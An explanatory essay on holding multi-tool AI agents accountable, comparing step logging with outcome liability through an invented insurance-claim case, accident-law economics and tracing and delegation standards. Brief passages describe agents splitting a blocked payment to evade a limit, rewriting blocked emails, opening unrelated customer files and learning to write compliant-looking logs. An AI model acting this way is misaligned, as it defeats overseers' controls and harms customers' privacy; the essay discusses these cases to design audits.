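# Logging every step or judging the result: accountability for AI agents that work across several tools

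## The two approaches and a worked example

Accountability for AI agents is the problem of establishing who is responsible for harm when software chooses its own steps toward a goal. Current AI agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and can query databases, move money and pass work to other agents. One task may therefore involve several companies and dozens of actions.

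One broad approach is step-level traceability, in which the companies involved record each action the agent takes and link it to the actions before it and to whoever is responsible for it. The other is outcome-based accountability, in which a person or company is responsible for what the agent brought about, and nobody has to establish how the agent did it.

### Agents, runs and traces

AI agents have no agreed definition, but the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists their common features: some independent planning, decision-making and action, over several steps, toward a goal that a user has set. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent keeps working, and it needs access to do so. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's article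 for business readers, mentions access to credentials, accounts and sometimes payment details, and notes that some agents work in the background for hours with nobody watching.

Ordinary business software also runs without anyone watching. A payroll program pays thousands of people a month, but it follows steps that a programmer fixed in advance. With an agent, the user sets the goal and the agent chooses how to reach it, changing its approach as new information comes in. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls the user's part goal autonomy and the software's part solution autonomy. The distinction is blurry in practice because most corporate deployments combine fixed rules with some autonomy, according to IMDA.

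An agent uses outside software through tool calls, which are requests such as a database query, a payment or an email. Another agent can also serve as a tool, so one company's agent may call a second company's agent much as it would call a database. Tools that take actions, rather than only look things up, have become more common. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) puts the share of tools that edit files, run code or execute transactions at 27% in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026.

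A run is everything an agent does between receiving a task and finishing or abandoning it. A trace is the linked records of a run, showing which step led to which. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, lists instructions, retrieved documents, tool calls, tool outputs and messages between agents among the things a system can record. A list of these items does not show which depended on which, and the survey calls the record of those relations execution provenance. A trace is an audit trail when a company keeps it as evidence so that someone other than the operator can check what happened.

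### An insurance claim in two versions

Take an invented case. An insurer uses an agent to settle household claims. A customer claims for a stolen laptop and attaches a photographed receipt for €1,900, which her policy covers in full. The run has five steps:

1. The agent reads the claim.
2. It queries the policy database and finds that the policy is valid.
3. It sends the receipt to another vendor's agent, which reads the total as €190.
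4. It calls a payment service, which transfers €190 to the claimant.
5. It emails the claimant that the insurer has settled her claim.

She receives €1,710 too little. The insurer is the deployer, the company that uses the agent. The vendor is the developer, the company that made the receipt-reading agent.

If the case is judged by its outcome, the insurer owes the claimant the difference between the €1,900 due under her policy and the €190 it paid. To show this, she needs her policy, her receipt and a bank statement. She does not need to know that an agent handled the claim or that a second agent read the receipt. Reed and colleagues describe regulation of this kind, in which a rule sets the result a firm has to achieve and the reason for any failure is, in theory, irrelevant. They contrast it with duties of care, which require a firm to use care and skill in identifying and reducing risks.

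With a trace, an investigator can work backwards from the payment. The €190 that left the account matches the agent's payment request and the vendor's reply, but not the receipt. The error entered at step 3, so the insurer knows which component to repair, which earlier claims to recheck and whom to approach about its own loss.

Responsibility is still partly unsettled, though, because the party that should answer for the error may well not be the one whose agent made it. The vendor's agent misread the receipt, but the insurer chose the vendor and let its own agent pay out on a figure that nobody had compared with the claim. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions for which a company should consider requiring human approval.

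In a different version of the example, the vendor's agent reads €1,900, the payment service transfers €1,900 and the email is accurate. The claimant is content and the accounts balance. But between steps 2 and 3, the insurer's agent opened the files of 40 customers who had nothing to do with the claim.

*The Compliance Gap* (2026), a paper on whether AI systems follow instructions about how to do a task, describes a close parallel from AI model testing. In its example, a system that produces a perfect summary by handing the work to a faster sub-agent scores the same as one that read every document as instructed. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that one cannot tell from a correct answer whether the tool calls behind it were justified.

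The 40 opened files matter even though the payment was correct. The ICO, the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, warns that agents may process more personal information than a task requires, and it describes connecting them to databases they do not need as poor implementation.

The 40 intrusions are themselves outcomes, and a rule could hold the insurer accountable for them. Reed and colleagues class data protection law as an outcome-based regime. But somebody has to discover an outcome before anyone can judge it, and in this version that depends on having recorded a step. The underpaid claimant knows the amount on her receipt. The 40 customers have no idea that anything happened, and neither does the insurer unless some system recorded which files the agent opened.

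### Recording, explaining, attributing and paying

Arguments about logging agents often merge four tasks that the insurance case pulls apart: recording actions, recording reasons, attributing responsibility and deciding who pays.

A log needs to record an action in enough detail for someone to reconstruct it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) separates coverage from fidelity. A log may contain an entry for a database call but omit the query and the data returned. For the second version of the claim, such a log would show that the agent used the policy database 41 times, but not whose files it opened.

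Recording reasons means keeping a model's chain of thought, the text it writes before it acts. This can help explain an agent's mistakes. IMDA describes a trial by Google and Singaporean government bodies in which an agent helped with applications for social assistance and, in a significant number of cases, included personal details that the application did not need. Testers who read the reasoning found that the agent sometimes treated the details as relevant, or presumed that it had to include everything it had received. But a stated reason is weaker evidence than a recorded action. Reed and colleagues, citing work by Fazl Barez and others, caution that a model's explanation can be plausible without necessarily reflecting the truth. An investigator can compare the agent's log of file reads with the database's own log, but has no equally simple way to check why the model opened the files.

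Attribution means naming the step, component or party responsible for a result. It usually requires a responsibility chain, the sequence linking whoever ordered an action to whatever carried it out. Nian and colleagues give the typical chain as user, agent, skill (an add-on that extends what the agent can do), tool and service. In one of their examples, a log records that Agent B called an outside service but omits that Agent A had delegated the task, which breaks the chain. If the insurer's log held only the payment request, the €190 would seem to originate with the insurer's own agent.

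Law and contract determine who pays, and that may not be the party that made the error. The insurer owes the claimant €1,710 even if the vendor made the whole error, and whether it can recover the money depends largely on its agreement with the vendor. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Jerry Caviston, chief executive of the software company Archive360, says the deploying organisation must be accountable for how it uses an agent, although a provider may share responsibility for a defect. That is a businessman's opinion in the trade press, not a statement of law, but the claimant would see the matter similarly.

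Payment is also only one kind of remedy. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) lists four, taken from the literature on public services: redress, which corrects the error; sanctions on those responsible; compensation for harm; and a guarantee of non-repetition. The insurer can provide redress by transferring €1,710 without knowing anything about step 3, but it can hardly promise that the error will not recur without that knowledge.

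### Accountability, auditability and auditing

The word "accountability" has no settled meaning. Cranefield and Oren cite a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 distinct conceptions of it. They also report a minimal consensus that accountability is a relation in which someone who performs a task for others afterwards answers for their conduct and results to those with a legitimate claim. The party held to account first describes what it did. Debate follows, and then a judgement with possible sanctions.

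*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes a similar relation, in which a "forum" judges an agent and can impose sanctions, and includes a further stage in which someone updates the AI. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) also requires identifiable actors, a way to question them and the possibility of consequences, and adds that records must support all three.

Nian and colleagues use narrower definitions. Accountability is the goal, and it means that an auditor can determine whether a system complied with policy and assign responsibility for violations. Auditability is a property of the system, which must produce, preserve and expose enough trustworthy evidence for the auditor to do this. Auditing is the work of reconstructing what happened, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. An insurer can own an auditable system that nobody audits, or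 commission an audit of a system whose records contain too little evidence to support any finding.

They define the result of a defensible audit as a verdict with five parts, V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). Here s is the action under examination, c is its context, ν is the finding on whether it complied with a stated policy, r is the responsible component or chain, and σ is the guarantee that protects the record against alteration. For the 40 files, s is the set of file reads and c is the claim then in progress. If company policy restricts the agent to the claimant's own file, ν is a violation. The chain r runs from the insurer through its agent to the policy database, and σ might come from a tamper-evident log, which makes later changes detectable. If the log omits the customer numbers, ν has no value, because the auditor cannot decide whether the agent broke the policy, however many events the log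 contains.

Nian and colleagues conclude from this framework that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is nearly true by definition, since they define accountability as what an auditor can determine from the record. The conclusion is less secure under the broader conception. In the first version of the insurance claim, the insurer can face the claimant, lose the argument and pay without a log, though in the information phase it could offer little more than an admission that the amount was wrong.

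### Positions between the extremes

The choice is wider than recording everything or recording nothing. The table applies five positions to the two versions of the claim.

| Position | What the insurer keeps | Underpayment of €1,710 | 40 unrelated files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full logging | Every action, plus recorded reasoning | The log leads to the vendor's misreading | The log shows the files and the model's stated reason |
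| Logging only actions with outside effects | The payment, the email and the exchange with the vendor | The log leads to the vendor's reply | No record, unless reading a file counts as an effect |
| Logging by risk | Detailed records of risky actions, thinner ones elsewhere | The log shows the payment, and the vendor's reply if the insurer ranked that step as risky | Depends on how the insurer ranked file access |
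| Logs opened only after harm | A full log that stays closed | The claimant's complaint opens it | Nobody complains, so it stays closed |
| Pure liability for results | Nothing beyond ordinary business records | The insurer pays; the cause may stay unknown | No consequence until somebody finds out |

Some designers of governance systems advocate full logging. In *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026), the agent's operating environment keeps "decision journals" of the context, reasoning, policy conditions, input sources and resulting actions, along with human approvals and overrides.

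Nian and colleagues ask for a narrower record, limited to "policy-relevant actions" and without the model's internal states. This is close to logging only outside effects, but their list also includes database queries, file operations and delegations, some of which change nothing in the world. If the insurer logged only outside effects, its record would include the payment but not the 40 file reads.

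Srikumar and Nguyen argue that the level of detail logged should depend on the risk. They give the example of a bank whose agents onboard clients, where storing and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool call would become impractical. They say an agent that summarises meeting notes needs less monitoring than one that runs compliance checks on a loan application. IMDA likewise advises companies to prioritise high-risk activities, such as database updates and financial transactions. Opening a customer's file is neither, so an insurer that treated these two examples as a complete list would miss the second version of the claim. In the same guidance, IMDA also suggests alerts for too many repeated tool calls in a short time, which might catch 40 file reads in a row.

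Keeping logs closed until harm occurs changes who may read them and when, but the insurer still records as before. This partly resembles the lightest form of supervision in IMDA's framework, in which the agent works without approvals, a human observes, and auditors may examine its actions afterward. Those auditors, however, don't have to wait for a complaint.

Pure liability is less common in practice than in principle. The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, leans toward it. According to Dickinson Wright, companies that build or run agents could face civil and criminal liability under the proposal when those agents hack into other systems. Existing outcome-based regimes are less strict than their wording suggests. A firm that followed a regulator's published guidance can often expect only to have to prevent the failure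 from recurring, and regulators find it hard to justify severe penalties for isolated lapses. Reed and colleagues call the resulting standard "due diligence", which they place above reasonable care and some way below an absolute obligation.

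## Theoretical arguments for each approach

Most of the theory behind outcome-based accountability comes from the economics of accident law, which compares two main rules. Under strict liability, whoever causes harm pays for it, however careful they were. Under negligence, they pay only if they took less care than a court considers adequate. Negligence is the more common rule, but strict liability is the closer model for judging an agent by its results because, unlike negligence, it does not require evidence about conduct.

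### Strict liability and negligence as incentives

*Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) gives an example in which an accident would cost its victims 100. If the injurer (the party whose activity causes the harm) takes no care, the probability of an accident is 15%, so the expected loss is 15. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the probability to 10%, so care and expected loss total 13. High care costs 6 and lowers the probability only to 8%, for a total of 14. Moderate care is best for society because its total is lowest, although high care would prevent more accidents. An injurer that must pay for every accident faces the same totals, so it also chooses moderate care.

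A negligence rule can lead the injurer to make the same choice. If the court requires moderate care, an injurer who takes it spends 3 and owes nothing, while a careless one expects to pay 15. But the court must then establish how much care the injurer took and how much would have been right, which requires knowing the cost and effect of each possible precaution. Under strict liability, the court needs to know only the size of the loss.

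Strict liability has a considerable advantage over negligence when applied to AI agents. To find an insurer negligent, a court might have to decide whether the insurer should have compared the vendor's figure with the amount claimed, and how many errors the comparison would have caught. The insurer is much better placed to answer these questions, and strict liability gives it a reason to do so.

Negligence also does not cover precautions that courts cannot check. Shavell's example is a driver: a court can establish how fast he was going but not how often he looks in the mirror. For the insurer, the equivalent might be how thoroughly its staff test each new version of the vendor's agent. Negligence also does not limit how much people engage in a risky activity. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, shows that an injurer who takes adequate care pays nothing for the accidents that still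 happen, and therefore engages in the activity too much. An insurer could use the agent to settle every claim, meet the court's standard and ignore the remaining errors.

Legal scholars have reached related conclusions by asking what an AI agent can intend. Areas of law such as copyright and criminal law often make liability depend on a state of mind. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, warn that this could shield the use of AI programs from liability, and recommend objective standards like those many areas of law already use. They do not regard the programs as the responsible actors. An objective standard need not impose strict liability. Under a standard of reasonable care, a court can ignore what the agent intended but still has to examine what the company did.

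In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose factors for deciding when the law should treat AI-generated conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. They draw on experiments in which agents persisted with goals and formed strategies. Persistence is a property of a sequence of actions, so a court applying their approach would probably want a log of the agent's steps.

### The conditions for strict liability

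Strict liability gives the right incentive only if somebody notices the harm, traces it to a defendant and can collect damages. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that determine whether liability or direct regulation works better: the chance of escaping suit, the inability to pay, administrative costs, and whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk.

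Suppose the insurer settles 5,000 claims a year and underpays 2% of them by €1,710 each. For €20,000 a year it could compare every reading with the amount claimed, which would cut the error rate to 0.5%. Assume for now that the missing money goes to a stranger's account, so the insurer gains nothing from an error, just as injurers in the standard model gain nothing from accidents.

| Yearly figures | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
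|---|---|---|
| Underpaid claims | 100 | 25 |
| Customers' losses | €171,000 | €42,750 |
| Cost of the precaution | €0 | €20,000 |
| Total cost to society | €171,000 | €62,750 |
| Insurer's cost if every victim claims | €171,000 | €62,750 |
| Insurer's cost if 10% of victims claim | €17,100 | €24,275 |

The precaution costs €20,000 and prevents 75 errors that would cause €128,250 in losses, so it is worth taking. An insurer that compensates every victim will take it. But if only 10% of victims notice and claim, the precaution saves the insurer just €12,825 in compensation, and the insurer does better without it. The insurer breaks even when about 15.6% of victims claim (€20,000 divided by €128,250).

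The 10% rate is invented, but low rates are plausible for small losses. Shavell cites estimates that administering the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. He also notes that nobody sues when a suit costs more than the harm, even if the threat of a suit would have led the injurer to take a cheap precaution.

Courts could correct for this without any log by raising damages. If injurers pay for a share *q* of the harm they cause, damages of 1/*q* times the harm restore the full incentive. At a claim rate of 10%, the insurer would owe each successful claimant ten times €1,710, or €17,100. An award above about €2,667 would be enough to make this particular precaution worth its cost. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages (damages beyond compensation) if and only if the injurer has a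 significant chance of escaping liability.

But the multiplier requires an estimate of *q*, which depends on how many victims never came forward. A log could help with the estimate, or it could raise *q* directly. Ten of the 100 underpaid customers complain. If investigators used the traces of those ten runs to find six more victims, perhaps by searching for receipts in the format that the vendor's agent misread, the rate would reach 16% and the precaution would pay for itself. The insurer has little reason to run that search, since each victim it finds costs it €1,710, so somebody else would need access to the log, or the insurer would need a duty to search. If the log has no other use, keeping and searching it should cost less than the €108,250 a year that the precaution is worth after its own cost.

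A real insurer also keeps the money it fails to pay. If compensation is limited to the missing €1,710, the insurer has no incentive to prevent the error, even if every victim claims, because it pays €1,900 either way. At a 10% claim rate, it would keep €153,900 a year from the 90 customers who did not claim. For the precaution to be worth its cost, each successful claimant would have to receive more than about €19,767, including the arrears. Polinsky and Shavell recognise a similar reason for extra damages, the removal of illicit gains, but confine it to malicious acts, whereas an insurer can profit from a misread receipt without malice.

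Damages set at a large multiple of the harm can exceed what a defendant is able to pay. A small vendor that owes more than it owns loses nothing further as the harm grows, so it takes too little care and too many risks. Shavell lists several responses, including minimum asset requirements and vicarious liability, which makes a party with some control over the injurer pay in its place. Holding the insurer liable for its vendor's errors would be a form of vicarious liability.

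Strict liability deals less well with the 40 unrelated files. If nobody ever learns of the intrusion, *q* is zero, and no multiplier can compensate for that. Shavell generally holds that liability has an advantage where victims naturally observe how harm comes about, whereas regulation may be better where the state must make an effort to discover it. By that test, liability suits the underpayment much better than the intrusion.

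### What a record of steps adds to a result

The economic case for step records starts from a different problem, in which a client pays a contractor whose effort it cannot see. The result depends on both effort and luck. Paying only for results gives the contractor a reason to work hard, but it also makes the contractor bear the risk of bad luck, and a risk-averse contractor demands extra pay for taking that risk.

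Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) shows when a contract benefits from using evidence beyond the result. Let *a* be effort, *x* the result and *y* an additional signal. The signal is worthless if the joint probability of *x* and *y* can be written as f(x, y | a) = g(x, y) · h(x | a), because *y* then adds nothing to what *x* reveals about effort. Otherwise, a contract that also uses *y* can improve on one that uses *x* alone, even if *y* is noisy.

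The vendor's agent may have misread the receipt because the vendor was careless or because the photograph was bad. If a careless vendor's agent misreads 2% of receipts and a careful vendor's misreads 0.5%, a single misreading is four times as likely from the careless vendor, which is weak evidence of carelessness. Suppose the log also shows whether the agent read the total a second time, and that careless vendors' agents skip this check in half of their runs and careful vendors' agents in 1%. A skipped check is then 50 times as likely from the careless vendor, so payment terms based on the check would expose a careful vendor to much less bad luck.

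The theorem supports selective records more strongly than full logging. A field that shows nothing about how careful anyone was, such as the server's name, does not improve the contract. The theorem also does not establish that a useful signal is worth collecting, or that the contractor will record it honestly.

Holmström's argument is also compatible with the case for strict liability. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, assumes that the parties are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about average gains and losses. Liability for the result alone gives a risk-neutral company the right incentive, provided it can pay for all the harm it causes. Holmström's argument becomes important when the company fears large losses, and such a company usually buys insurance. In Shavell's later account, a liability insurer that can observe care sets premiums to match it, so full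 cover does not weaken the incentive to take care. If the insurer cannot observe care, full cover would invite carelessness, so the typical policy is partial and care tends to fall below the ideal. Evidence of the company's conduct is therefore useful to insurers even when the liability rule ignores conduct.

Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies the economics of delegation to AI agents. Kolt doubts that the usual solutions (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) will work well on software that makes decisions people cannot interpret, at great speed and scale. He calls for both visibility and liability. The doubt about incentives seems right for the software itself, but it has less force for the companies that build and run it, because they respond to costs like other companies.

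### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Because many officials contribute to a government's decisions, it is hard to identify anyone who is morally responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) extended the problem to software, which teams and companies assemble from parts made by others.

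AI agents increase the number of parties that contribute to an outcome, and they do so while the system is running. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* describes failures that arise at the boundaries between organisations, and gives the example of a bank's mortgage chatbot. A customer takes out the mortgage it recommends and later learns that the mortgage was unsuitable. To find out why, the bank needs to know which version of the model was running, with what settings, and who had approved it. In many organisations that information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

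Strict liability is a simpler approach that names the responsible party in advance and lets it recover its losses from the others involved. Nissenbaum recommended strict liability for defective consumer software, along with clearer standards of care, but insisted that paying compensation is different from being accountable.

Making one party responsible works less well when several can reduce the risk. In another of Shavell's examples, the total cost is 15 if neither injurer nor victim takes care, 13 if only the injurer does, 14 if only the victim does and 11 if both do. Strict liability alone leads to a total of 13, because victims who expect full compensation have no reason to be careful. Every rule that lowers the total to 11 requires a court to judge how careful at least one party was. An insurer and its vendor are in a similar position. If the insurer always pays and can never recover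 the money from the vendor, the vendor has little reason to read receipts carefully. A contract can fix this, for example with a set charge for each misread receipt, but the two companies then need a record of which agent misread it.

### Does accountability require auditability?

Nian and colleagues argue that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. Their argument depends on defining accountability as something an auditor determines from the record. They answer four opposing views: that existing monitoring tools are enough, that blocking bad actions matters more than auditing them, that better-behaved models will make audits less important, and that auditing is too costly or invasive. The four do not include strict liability, which is arguably the most direct challenge.

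A court applying strict liability to the underpaid claim could order payment without any finding about compliance. The system would still be unaccountable under Nian and colleagues' definition, even after the customer had received everything she was due. That definition is defensible for establishing whether somebody broke a rule, but it is false as a claim about what it takes to make somebody answer for harm.

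Strict liability can still require some record, because the victim must prove that the defendant caused the loss. Shavell explains why economists also want that requirement. A polluting firm that had to pay for every cancer in its area, including those it did not cause, might abandon production that society would want. The insurance customer can prove the link with her policy, but someone whose server was damaged by an unknown agent has no contract and needs some record of whose agent it was.

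Finding a person to hold accountable for an agent's actions may be even harder. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) excerpts a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who argues that for two thousand years nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to corporations and Hindu idols, have acted through human officeholders whom the law could locate, question and replace. AI agents sometimes act with no identifiable human in that position. Rajagopalan concludes that this is an enforcement problem, and that legal personhood for agents is neither necessary nor sufficient to solve it.

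Strict liability therefore requires a record of identity but not of method, a much smaller requirement than the five-part verdict of Nian and colleagues. Their claim is strongest where the rule concerns the conduct itself, as with the 40 files, though even there the database, rather than the agent, could supply the record.

### Objections to step records

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that an automated process is fair. This claim concerns a program's code, not a record of what the program did, so it is not an argument against logging, though critics of logging could cite it as one. Part of the paper's reasoning is that code alone does not show what the program did. A lottery's code may describe a fair draw, but an operator could run it many times and publish only the result it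 likes. A reliable log of every run would reveal this.

Other parts of the argument do apply to logs. A program records only the events its designers chose to record, and whoever controls the file can rewrite it to include events that never happened. Disclosure may also be unnecessary. Kroll and colleagues recommend designing systems around invariants, facts that hold whatever the input. If the policy database releases only the claimant's own file, the agent cannot open 40 others, so nobody has to search a log to check whether it did. An auditor would still need evidence that the restriction was in force at the time.

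Kroll and colleagues do not favour judging results alone either. In a 2016 summary of the work, they point out that a credit application may contain the applicant's gender, or an address that suggests their race. The application and the decision do not show whether the lender used this information in that case, although testing many applications can reveal some kinds of discrimination. The researchers conclude that transparency and outside testing both fail when used alone.

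A second objection is that companies and agents will optimise for a tidy log. Kroll and colleagues discuss the same problem with tax audits, where people who know the warning signs can avoid showing them, and cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. A company might have staff approve hundreds of payments unread because the log has a field for approval. If a developer rewards a model for compliant-looking records, the model may learn to write them. The usual defences are random checks, which nobody can prepare for, and measures close to what matters, such as a bank's record of a payment, which is harder to fake than a box marked "approved". Results can also be manipulated. For example, an insurer judged by its number of complaints could make complaining harder.

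Rules about steps may also keep outdated methods in use. A rule requiring a person to compare every receipt with the claim would remain in force after software could do it with fewer errors. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that regulation fails to reduce risk appropriately because regulators know too little about the risk. Liability also fails in that model because some injurers escape suit or cannot pay. The objection holds against rules that prescribe steps, but a duty to record whatever steps a company chooses leaves the company free to change them.

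The two approaches overlap in practice, because courts and regulators will use the records to decide what a careful company should have done. Companies that fear a mistaken finding of negligence may then take excessive care, a result Shavell attributes to Craswell and Calfee. Better logs could make this less likely by giving courts an accurate account of what the company did, but they would not correct a standard of care that a court had set too high.

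## How a step record is built across tools and companies

To trace the €190 back to the vendor's misreading, an investigator needs records from the insurer, the vendor and the payment service. Each company keeps its own logs, so the investigator can combine them only if the companies store compatible fields and share an identifier for the run.

### The record of one run

In the first version of the claim, the insurer's agent takes five steps. If the insurer's claims manager put the agent to work, it acts on her behalf. (The claimant benefits from the payment but gave the agent no instructions.) Every record then contains the same run identifier, 8841, and the same acting agent, and lists the claims manager as the person it acts for. The other fields differ from step to step.

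| Step | Parent steps | Tool | Arguments | Response | Approval | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Claims inbox | Claim number | Laptop, €1,900, photographed receipt | Not required | 10:02:01 |
| 2 | 1 | Policy database | Policy number | Valid, full cover | Not required | 10:02:03 |
| 3 | 1 | Vendor's receipt agent | Photograph | Total of €190 | Not required | 10:02:05 |
| 4 | 2 and 3 | Payment service | €190, claimant's account | Accepted | None | 10:02:14 |
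| 5 | 4 | Email | Message to claimant | Sent | Not required | 10:02:16 |

The parent steps in the table are the earlier steps whose results the agent used. The payment relied on both the policy check and the vendor's reply, so it has two parents. Logging formats often define the term more narrowly. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format in which the parent of a record is the record before it. By that rule, the policy query would be the parent of the receipt reading, although the vendor never used the query's result.

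If a log leaves out these dependencies, an investigator has to infer them. That is easy here because €190 appears in both the vendor's reply and the payment request. It would be harder if the agent had added up several receipts.

### Passing an identifier between companies

The number 8841 is no help in searching the vendor's logs unless the insurer sends it along with the receipt. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a web standard, defines a header for this purpose, which is a line of technical information that accompanies a web request. One of the standard's examples has this value:

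`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

The first two characters give the version. The next 32 are the trace identifier, which stays the same for the whole run. The following 16 identify the caller's current request, and the last two show whether the caller may have recorded it.

When the vendor receives the header, it can store both identifiers with its record of the receipt reading. If its agent calls another service, the vendor forwards the same trace identifier but replaces the 16-character request identifier with one for the new request. Anyone who later collects the logs can search for the trace identifier and use the request identifiers to work out which call led to which.

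This can fail where a request passes from one company to another. The standard tells services to forward the header, but it also lets them restart the trace with a new identifier, for example to stop an outside service from linking their requests. They may also restart it for security, since an attacker could send forged identifiers that make the monitoring data unusable or trigger enough recording to raise the service's costs. Some systems record only a sample of traces, such as one in a hundred, and a caller can recommend that the next service record a request but cannot require it.

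If the vendor restarts the trace, the insurer's log ends with a request to the vendor, and the vendor's log begins with a request that seems unrelated. The vendor could link the two logs by storing the insurer's identifier beside its own.

Even an unbroken trace does not identify the people involved, because the W3C standard forbids personal information in trace headers. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) therefore treats the standard as a possible basis that needs additions for identity, delegation and authorisation.

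Companies also need common names for what they record. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, publishes such names for AI agents. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines span types such as `invoke_agent` for calling an agent and `execute_tool` for using a tool. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, recommends that the calling agent record the hand-off and the called agent record its own work under its own name. For step 3, the insurer's agent would record that it called the receipt reader, and the vendor's agent would record how it read the receipt.

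A log that follows these conventions can still lack details that an audit needs. Only the type of operation and the AI provider are always required in the record of a call to an agent, while the agent's name and version are required when available. Message contents are optional, and OpenTelemetry warns that they are likely to contain personal data. By default, the insurer's record of step 3 could therefore show that one agent called another but leave out the photograph and the €190. There is also no published field for a person who approved the action or for the person on whose behalf the agent acted.

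### Recording who delegated the work

Existing standards for controlling access to accounts and data can supply part of what is missing. OAuth, a widely used family of standards, lets software use an account without knowing the owner's password. The software presents a token, a digital pass that specifies what the software may do. Under OAuth's token exchange standard, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2020, a token can identify both a person and the software acting on that person's behalf.

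Suppose the vendor's agent has to fetch the photographed receipt from the insurer's document store. Its token could contain these entries:

```
{
  "sub": "claims-manager",
  "act": {
    "sub": "vendor-receipt-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "insurer-claims-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The first line names the claims manager as the person on whose behalf the agents act. The outer "act" entry (for "actor") names the vendor's agent, which is making the request. The nested entry names the insurer's agent, which passed the work on. A third agent would add another layer. Under the standard, the document store must ignore the nested entries when deciding whether to grant access, so they are mainly useful to someone who reads the record later. Nesting is optional, so a valid token may name only the current actor.

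*AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes signed tokens for agents, with machine-readable limits on what each agent may do. Nian and colleagues object that these tokens cover only the moment of authorisation. A token could show that the vendor's agent had permission to open the receipt, but not whether the agent read the total as €190 or €1,900.

The document store also has to copy the chain into its log. Compare two possible entries for the same request:

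```
10:02:07  vendor-receipt-agent  read receipt  allowed

10:02:07  vendor-receipt-agent  read receipt  allowed
          on behalf of: claims-manager
          delegated by: insurer-claims-agent
```

An investigator with only the first entry would see that an outside company's software had opened a customer's document, but not who had asked for it. The vendor could say that the insurer's agent sent the task, but the investigator could not confirm this from the insurer's log.

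Nian and colleagues measure this failure by the share of relevant actions for which an auditor can recover the whole responsibility chain. If the relevant actions are the five steps and the document request, and only the request has a broken chain, the score is five out of six, or 83%. This score makes the log look better than it is, because the chain breaks at the only point where an outside company opened the insurer's data.

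Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose separate delegation records showing who gave authority to whom, its scope and any limits on its use. Each party may add to the chain of delegation but may not remove or reorder the names already in it. They also want a record of every change in permission, such as an approval, a restriction or a withdrawal, so that an auditor can tell what the agent was allowed to do at any moment.

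### Five conditions for a usable record

Nian and colleagues require the system that keeps the log to have five properties, one for each part of the audit verdict described earlier. They argue that an audit needs all five because each can fail while the others hold.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log includes the payment but not the amount |
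| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log includes two payments of €950 but not the blocked request for €1,900 before them |
| Policy checkability | Can the auditor decide whether the agent complied? | No record has a field for approval |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The document store's log names only the vendor's agent |
| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | An employee can edit the log without detection |

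As an example of the second row, suppose the insurer blocks unapproved payments above €1,000. The agent requests €1,900, the system refuses, and the agent sends two payments of €950 instead. Both comply with the limit, and only the record of the refusal suggests that the agent evaded it. Nian and colleagues describe a similar case in which an agent rewrites an email after a policy check blocks it. They say current tools rarely record retries, approvals and hand-offs as distinct phases of a run.

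Deciding whether an agent complied with a policy requires specific fields, which may be spread across the records of several steps. If any of those fields is missing from the records of every step that could have supplied it, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent complied.

Suppose a policy requires a person to approve each payment before the agent makes it. To check compliance, the auditor needs the time of the payment, the approver's identity and the time of the approval. At 5,000 claims a year and five records per run, the insurer's log grows by 25,000 records a year. If none of them has an approval field, the auditor cannot tell whether any of the 5,000 payments complied. The insurer would need to add that field to the payment record, since more detail about receipts, policies or response times would not help.

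The field also needs an explicit value when nobody approved the payment. In the record of step 4, the value is "none", which establishes a violation. If the field were blank, the auditor could not tell whether nobody gave approval or the system failed to record it. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the same ambiguity for whole phases of a run, and suggest that systems may have to record when each phase begins and ends.

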